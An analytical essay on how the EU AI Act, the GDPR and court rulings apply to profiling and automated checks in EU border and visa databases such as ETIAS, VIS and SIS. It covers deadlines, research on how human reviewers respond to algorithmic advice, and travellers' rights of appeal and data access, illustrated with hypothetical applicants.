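The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Digital Omnibus, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties. It did not change the first paragraph of Article 111, which sets the special deadline for the EU's large databases. It replaced only the article's second paragraph and added a fourth. The first paragraph is also unchanged in the amended text that Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces.

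Annex X lists the laws behind all six linked databases and the interoperability scheme, so the deadline covers AI in any of them.

| Date | What happens | Changed by the Omnibus? |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Ban on predicting crime from profiles begins | No |
| 2 August 2027 | AI in the large databases must be in service before this date to get the 31 December 2030 deadline | No |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties begin for Annex III uses, including borders and policing | Yes, from 2 August 2026 |
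| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties begin for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Yes, from 2 August 2027 |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for public authorities' other high-risk systems that were already in use | No, but more systems now qualify |
| 31 December 2030 | Deadline for AI in the large databases that was in service before 2 August 2027 | No |

The face matching that eu-LISA brought into use in May 2025 therefore has until the end of 2030 to comply. If ETIAS starts in June 2027 with AI in its screening, the authorities could profile applicants for three and a half years before the duties applied. If it starts in 2028, the duties would apply from the first day. They should also apply from the first day to AI in the new visa profiling, which countries are due to introduce by early 2030. VIS is already running, but the cut-off refers to the AI component, not the database.

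The Omnibus also created a gap between the cut-off for the large databases and the start of the general duties. A component that enters service in that gap, such as in October 2027, would on the most natural reading count as an ordinary public system. It would have until 2 August 2030 to comply, five months less than a component that started in July 2027.

Until 2030, Article 111 imposes only one specific duty for AI already in these databases, and it is indirect. The EU must take the Act's requirements into account whenever it evaluates one of the databases.

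### Reasons for the delay and objections to it

Legislators postponed the general duties mainly because technical standards, official guidance and national supervisors were not ready, and because they expected compliance to cost much more without them. The Commission was partly responsible because it missed its 2 February 2026 deadline for the high-risk guidelines. According to IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*, the delay played a key role in speeding the Omnibus through. More than 110 businesses had lobbied for a two-year pause. The final guidelines were due by the end of 2026 (EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026)).

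The case for a later date is partly practical, because eu-LISA also needs standards to test against. But border agencies are few, publicly funded and already used to supervision, so the costs to thousands of companies are a much weaker reason to give these agencies more time.

The 2030 date for the large databases is older than the Omnibus. AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 177*, part of the preamble, justifies it only as an exception made "in light of public accountability". That makes more sense as a reason for having a deadline at all than as a reason for delaying it, because most private high-risk systems already in use before the duties begin never have to comply unless their design changes significantly. The Commission's original 2021 proposal would have given the existing databases a similar exemption.

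The EDPS argued in October 2023 that AI in the large databases should have to comply as soon as the Act applied. Protect Not Surveil, a coalition of digital rights and migrants' rights groups, objected in March 2024 that the Act had created a weaker regime for migrants, citing the closed register and the late deadline among its examples. Niovi Vavoula, co-author of the legal study of algorithm-assisted decisions, has argued that the Act falls short at Europe's borders.

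These critics have a strong case for systems that have not opened yet. Changing a database that millions of travellers already depend on takes time, but eu-LISA can still test a screening rule for bias before ETIAS flags anyone. ETIAS will also keep a refused applicant's file for five years, so a refusal in 2029 that resulted from an untested rule would stay on record until 2034, more than three years after the deadline.

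## Human review, access to data and appeals

When critics say that automated checks flag the wrong people, governments usually reply that an official looks at each flag. The revised visa system, the airline checks and ETIAS all depend on this human review. Several recent studies have tested how people behave when a computer has already given them an answer, though none of those below took place at a border.

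### How people use a computer's advice

Reviewers can rely too much on a computer's advice, for example by ignoring evidence against it (automation bias), or reject the advice even when it is better than their own judgment (algorithm aversion).

A 2022 study by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc found a third pattern, which they called selective adherence. In experiments in the Netherlands, participants judged teachers with the help of a prediction that conflicted with other evidence. In the first two experiments, with 605 and 904 people, participants did not follow a computer more readily than a human expert. But in the second, they were more likely to accept a poor rating if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the rating came from software or from a person. The effect did not appear in a third experiment with 1,345 civil servants, perhaps because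 the recent childcare benefit scandal had made them wary of discrimination.

In *'Just like I thought'*, a 2023 experiment with a mock predictive policing system, Dutch police officers followed advice that agreed with their professional intuition, and explaining the advice did not affect their trust in it. An officer who already suspects young men of a certain nationality is therefore unlikely to correct a rule that flags them.

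*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the largest experiments on people overseeing biased software, run by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. In the first stage, 528 volunteers did timed sums and played a game in which they could repay or keep money lent to them. The researchers then trained software to predict who would do well, with a "generic" version that used gender and nationality and a "fair" version that did not.

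Then 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany each chose one volunteer from each of 12 pairs of these volunteers, as if deciding whom to hire or lend to. About a third had no advice, a third had advice from the fair software and a third had advice from the generic software. Their pay depended on how well one of the volunteers they chose had done.

Without advice, the professionals favoured women. The fair software removed this preference, and the generic software, which favoured men, turned it into a bias against women. The generic software also led them to discriminate against Italians. They had been told that using it could make them discriminate. They were no more likely to follow the fair version than the generic one.

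Even when the software rated one applicant clearly higher, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, according to the team's conference paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the software. The paper therefore describes algorithm aversion rather than automation bias, but the biased advice still changed who got the job or loan.

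Reviewers can reject much of a computer's advice and still let its bias affect their decisions, which weakens a common defence of human review. German officials drop more than half of the airline cases that the computer flags. This shows that they don't simply approve them, but not that their decisions are free of the computer's bias.

### Time pressure and real caseloads

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts made 560 computer-assisted estimates of the share of tumour cells in tissue samples. In 67 cases they switched to the software's answer on whether the share was above 25%. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases and abandoned a correct judgment in the other 38, about 7% of all estimates. Time pressure did not make these wrong changes more common, but made the errors larger.

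Training may help reviewers reject wrong advice. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) asked 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point to identify a target in seven or ten seconds, then let them reconsider after advice from an algorithm or a human analyst. The cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9% for 702 similar members of the public in nine countries. The cadets had studied military uses of AI, but they had also chosen a military career and volunteered for the survey, so the study can't show that training caused the difference.

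Field trials of algorithmic advice have had more encouraging results. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial with a sample of 4,681, in which child protection workers used an algorithm's predictions to decide which reports to investigate. Hospital admissions for child injuries fell by 21%, and the workers did not follow the predictions mechanically. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a second trial, with 4,752 referrals in Northampton County in the United States. Supervisors who saw a risk score sent more help to the children at highest risk. There were fewer later reports of maltreatment and no sign that racial gaps widened.

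But officials don't always use scores as their designers intended. In *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment*, Arni and Körtner (2026) gave job-centre staff predictions of how long people would stay unemployed, to get the staff to spend more time on those at risk of long-term unemployment. The staff changed their behaviour, but not in the intended way. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) read transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that they ignored middling scores and paid attention to extreme ones. ETIAS officials will not be able to make this distinction, because an application either fits a screening rule or does not.

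### What this suggests about border officials

Conditions for good review are probably worse for border and visa officials than they were in the child protection trials. A child protection worker who closes a case may hear if the child is hurt later, but an official who refuses a visa never learns whether the applicant would have gone home on time. In the Joint Research Centre's study, the professionals asked for feedback on whether their decisions had been right. The EES could eventually provide that feedback for people whom officials approve.

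Officials also have more reason to fear wrongly approving a traveller than wrongly refusing one. Officials who approve someone who later commits an attack may face an inquiry, while refusing a harmless traveller will have no consequences for them. Participants in the hiring and lending experiment were paid for good choices and did not face this imbalance, so the results may understate how often officials will accept a flag.

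When real risks are rare, reviewers can instead become too quick to dismiss alerts. In a 2005 experiment by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching cluttered images for a target missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in 100 did. A reviewer who has dismissed hundreds of false terrorism hits may therefore dismiss the real one as well, which would spare most innocent people but defeat the purpose of the system.

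Haitsma (2023), in *Regulating algorithmic discrimination through adjudication*, criticises the EU's Court of Justice for overlooking automation bias in its 2022 ruling on airline data, which relied heavily on manual review. The later AI Act requires trained people to oversee high-risk systems, and they must at least be aware of this bias. Neither the ruling nor the Act requires authorities to measure the bias, for instance by adding files with known answers to a reviewer's queue.

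### When a score is itself a decision

The quality of review also affects people's legal rights. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, including profiling, if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, decisions necessary for a contract, and decisions based on explicit consent.

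An authority can try to avoid Article 22 by having an official sign each decision. The Court of Justice limited that approach in December 2023 in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21). A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank decided. The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the woman would have had no useful remedy, because SCHUFA would say it had decided nothing and the bank could not explain the score.

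ETIAS divides the work in much the same way. The Central Unit at Frontex writes the profile, and a national office decides. If the Court extended its reasoning to ETIAS, a hit on a screening rule could count as a decision by Frontex.

It isn't clear whether the SCHUFA ruling would apply to border profiling. In that case, a poor score led to refusal almost every time. In the invented ETIAS example about restaurant workers, officials refused only 7% of the people the rule flagged, which suggests that they did not draw strongly on it. But applicants without any hit are approved automatically, so nobody in the 7% would have been refused without the flag. A lawyer for one of them could argue that the test is how strongly the official relied on the flag in that case, not how often officials dismiss flags in general. No EU court has yet ruled on this question.

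Winning the argument would probably not end the profiling, since the ETIAS law authorises it. The main benefit would be the right to an explanation, which the Court strengthened in February 2025 in the Dun & Bradstreet Austria case (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer was entitled to know, in an intelligible form, how the company had used personal data to reach that result. A mathematical formula would not be enough, but it might be enough to explain how different data would have changed the outcome. If the company claims a trade secret, it must give the information to the regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

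In November 2025 the Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of a "Digital Omnibus" on data rules, separate from the one that delayed the AI Act. Its draft replaced the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of cases in which they are allowed. It also let companies use them for contracts even if a human could make the same decision. EDRi welcomed a Council draft that appeared to drop the changes to the structure of Article 22 in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026) and will now negotiate with Parliament. The contract clause would hardly affect border authorities. Turning the right into a list of permissions could affect them more, because the Court of Justice read Article 22 as a general prohibition in its SCHUFA ruling.

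### Which data protection law applies

A flagged person's rights depend on who holds the data.

| Authority | Main data protection law | Who handles complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Consulates, border guards, asylum offices, ETIAS national units, benefit offices | GDPR | National data protection authority |
| Police, and most work of the airline passenger units | Law Enforcement Directive, through national laws | National data protection authority |
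| Frontex, including the ETIAS Central Unit, and eu-LISA | Regulation 2018/1725, the GDPR's counterpart for EU bodies | EDPS |
| Europol | Its own regulation, with parts of Regulation 2018/1725 | EDPS |

Regulation 2018/1725 repeats the GDPR's rule on automated decisions and its right to an explanation almost word for word, so the SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet rulings should guide its interpretation. The Law Enforcement Directive also restricts fully automated decisions, but its right of access does not include the logic behind them. The 2022 airline ruling partly fills that gap for passengers. British authorities apply Britain's own version of the GDPR. None of these laws gives a traveller a practical way to question an American official's risk assessment.

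### Marta appeals

Suppose ETIAS is running and a rule about young restaurant workers flags Marta, the 26-year-old waitress. No country supplied the data behind the hit, so her case goes to Spain, where she said she would stay first. The Spanish unit refuses her application and ticks "illegal immigration risk" on the standard form.

The form is clearer about some other grounds. It has separate entries for a lost or stolen passport listed in SIS, an SIS entry ban, and a negative opinion from another country, which the form must name. Marta gets a vague ground and whatever the official writes in the compulsory text box, so she may not suspect that a rule was involved.

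A refused traveller has to appeal in the courts of the country that refused her, under that country's procedures. If visa refusals are a guide, these procedures vary a great deal. Visa applicants refused by Spain have two months to go to a court in Madrid. Those refused by Germany have one month to sue in Berlin, and since July 2025 they can no longer ask the consulate for a free reconsideration first. Hiring a lawyer may cost more than a two-week holiday.

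An applicant refused a visa because another country objected may need to bring separate proceedings in each country. In 2020 the Court of Justice ruled on two people whom the Netherlands had refused visas because Hungary and Germany objected. The court held that the Dutch authorities had to name the objecting country and give the essence of its reasons. But only the objecting country's courts, not the Dutch courts, could examine whether the objection was justified.

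Applying again would be cheaper but would probably fail. The same rule would flag her again, and ETIAS also checks new applications against earlier refusals, so the second application would trigger two hits instead of one.

### Asking for the data

Marta can also ask to see her data, which is easier with ETIAS than with the older databases. She can write to the Central Unit at Frontex or to the Spanish unit, and the unit she contacts must reply within 30 days. If it refuses to correct her data, it must explain why in writing and tell her how to challenge the decision.

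Karaiskou and Vavoula welcome the central contact point but doubt that it will work as intended. Applicants type in their own details, so there may be many requests to correct mistakes, and the Central Unit could simply pass them all on to national units. Where applicants complain depends on which body answered their request. If Frontex refused Marta's request, she would complain to the EDPS and then go to the EU's courts. If the Spanish unit refused it, she would go to Spain's data protection authority or a Spanish court. Her appeal against the travel refusal is separate from both of these.

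These rights can solve the problem of a mistaken database match. Rafael, the Brazilian builder whose cancelled Belgian ban stayed in SIS, can ask to see the alert and have it deleted. But correcting data can't help someone whom a profile has described accurately. Marta's file will correctly list her age as 26, her job in a restaurant and the city where she lives.

She would therefore have to challenge the rule itself. If the 2022 airline ruling also applies to ETIAS, the judge is entitled to see the criteria, and so is Marta unless state security is at stake. But the rule belongs to Frontex, an EU agency, so a Spanish judge would have to get it from there. A judge who thought the rule discriminatory would then ask the Court of Justice to decide, because national courts cannot declare EU acts invalid. A ruling usually takes more than a year.

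Kofi, the Ghanaian electrician, would have even less information. According to Karaiskou and Vavoula, the standard visa refusal form has 17 boxes, and four of them could conceal a match with a profile, including the one for "reasonable doubts" that the applicant will leave. The section for additional remarks appears to be optional. The revised visa law also lets countries withhold the opinions that officials write when they check a hit. A country that does this can also withhold its reasons for doing so, and Kofi would have to ask the data protection authority to check on his behalf.

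### Who uses these rights

Very few people ask to see the data held on them, or to have it corrected or deleted. Karaiskou and Vavoula report that between September 2011 and December 2015 there were only a few dozen requests for access to data in the visa system, and even fewer for correction or deletion. Countries were still introducing the system at the time, but the numbers were also low for SIS and Eurodac.

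These figures are a poor measure of how many records are wrong, since about half the officials FRA interviewed in 2015 and 2016 mentioned data entry mistakes. Lack of information explains the figures better. Only 11% of about 570 visa applicants interviewed for the same study said they had received information on the application form about how their data would be used. Others may lack a lawyer or fear that a complaint will count against them next time.

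The Commission publishes the number of visa applications and refusals for each consulate, but not how many people appealed or won. These statistics therefore look the same whether a consulate loses half its appeals or none.

People listed in SIS have the strongest formal rights. They can sue in any participating country over an alert that another country entered, and the countries have agreed to enforce one another's final judgments. So Rafael could go to a Spanish court about the Belgian alert. ETIAS and the visa system do not offer the same choice of court. SIS law also requires each country to report every year how many people asked for access or correction, how many went to court and how many won.

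### Supervisors working together

Rafael's case involves two data protection authorities. Spain's can investigate how the guard at Madrid handled the hit, but only Belgium's can order the Belgian immigration office to delete the alert. National authorities and the EDPS cooperate on such problems through the Coordinated Supervision Committee, which works within the European Data Protection Board. The committee started in 2019 and has gradually replaced separate groups for SIS, the visa system and other databases.

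The committee's members exchange information, help one another with inspections, agree on common interpretations and promote people's rights. The committee publishes a joint report every two years, which must include national figures on SIS requests and court cases. It cannot order a country to correct a record. Each authority keeps its own powers, budget and priorities, so a well-prepared Spanish complaint may still wait behind other work in Brussels.

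Joint work has had practical results. In 2016 the group then responsible for the visa system found that some countries answered access requests immediately while others took 30 days, and that deletion could take 60. The revised visa law sets a one-month limit for both and gives a country seven days to pass a request to the country that entered the data. The group's other main finding was that refused applicants needed to be told about their rights, a problem that is harder to fix with a deadline.

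### Proposed remedies and the security objections

Karaiskou and Vavoula want the refusal to include a plain-language explanation of each profile hit and the facts that the official considered. For a database match, they want it to name the system, as the EDPS has recommended, and the country that entered the data, where the rules allow.

The strongest security objection is that a letter mentioning SIS would warn a suspect whose travels police are secretly tracking through a covert alert. Leaving out the database only in those cases would not help, because the omission itself would be a warning. One answer would be to give everyone refused for security reasons the same general wording and let a judge see the source. Harmless people in that group would get less information than they could safely have, but the much larger group refused over immigration risks would still get a full explanation.

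Disclosing a rule's logic is more contentious. The Dun & Bradstreet ruling suggests telling people how different data would have changed the result. For ETIAS, this could mean telling Marta that the system would not have flagged her if she were an electrician, but other applicants could then falsely claim to be electricians to avoid being flagged.

But ETIAS will reveal part of this anyway. Applicants without a hit should usually hear within minutes, so a slower answer will suggest that something matched. A smuggling network could submit applications listing different occupations and see which were delayed. If there were 20 job groups, testing them all would cost €400 in fees. Frontex might notice a series of almost identical applications, but secrecy still protects these rules less well than officials may assume. It will probably do more to stop honest applicants, who apply once, from understanding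 a refusal than to stop smugglers from learning the rules.

Extending the single contact point to all the databases would help people like Rafael, who may not know which country listed them. The interoperability law already provides for a web portal that directs people with linked identity files to the right authority. However, criminals might use a contact point that answers for every system to find out whether the police are looking for them. For police data, countries can have the data protection authority check the file and tell the person only that it has done so. In November 2023 the Court of Justice held that people must be able to challenge the outcome of such a check in court. A single contact point could use the same procedure for police alerts and give full answers about other data, though it would need a reliable way to confirm the identity of people writing from abroad.

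Collective complaints suit profiling best, because discrimination is visible only across many files and a refused applicant sees only their own. Under the GDPR, a person can ask a non-profit organisation to complain on their behalf, but each country decides whether organisations may complain without being asked. Campaign groups brought the cases against the Dutch SyRI system and Britain's traffic-light system for visa applications.

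Governments could object that an organisation might sue mainly to obtain and publish the rules. A court can prevent this by examining the rules in private and publishing only its conclusions, as it might for a trade secret. The organisation must then trust the judge's reading of evidence it has not seen, and the judge must know enough statistics to notice when a rule flags 24 harmless travellers for every overstayer.
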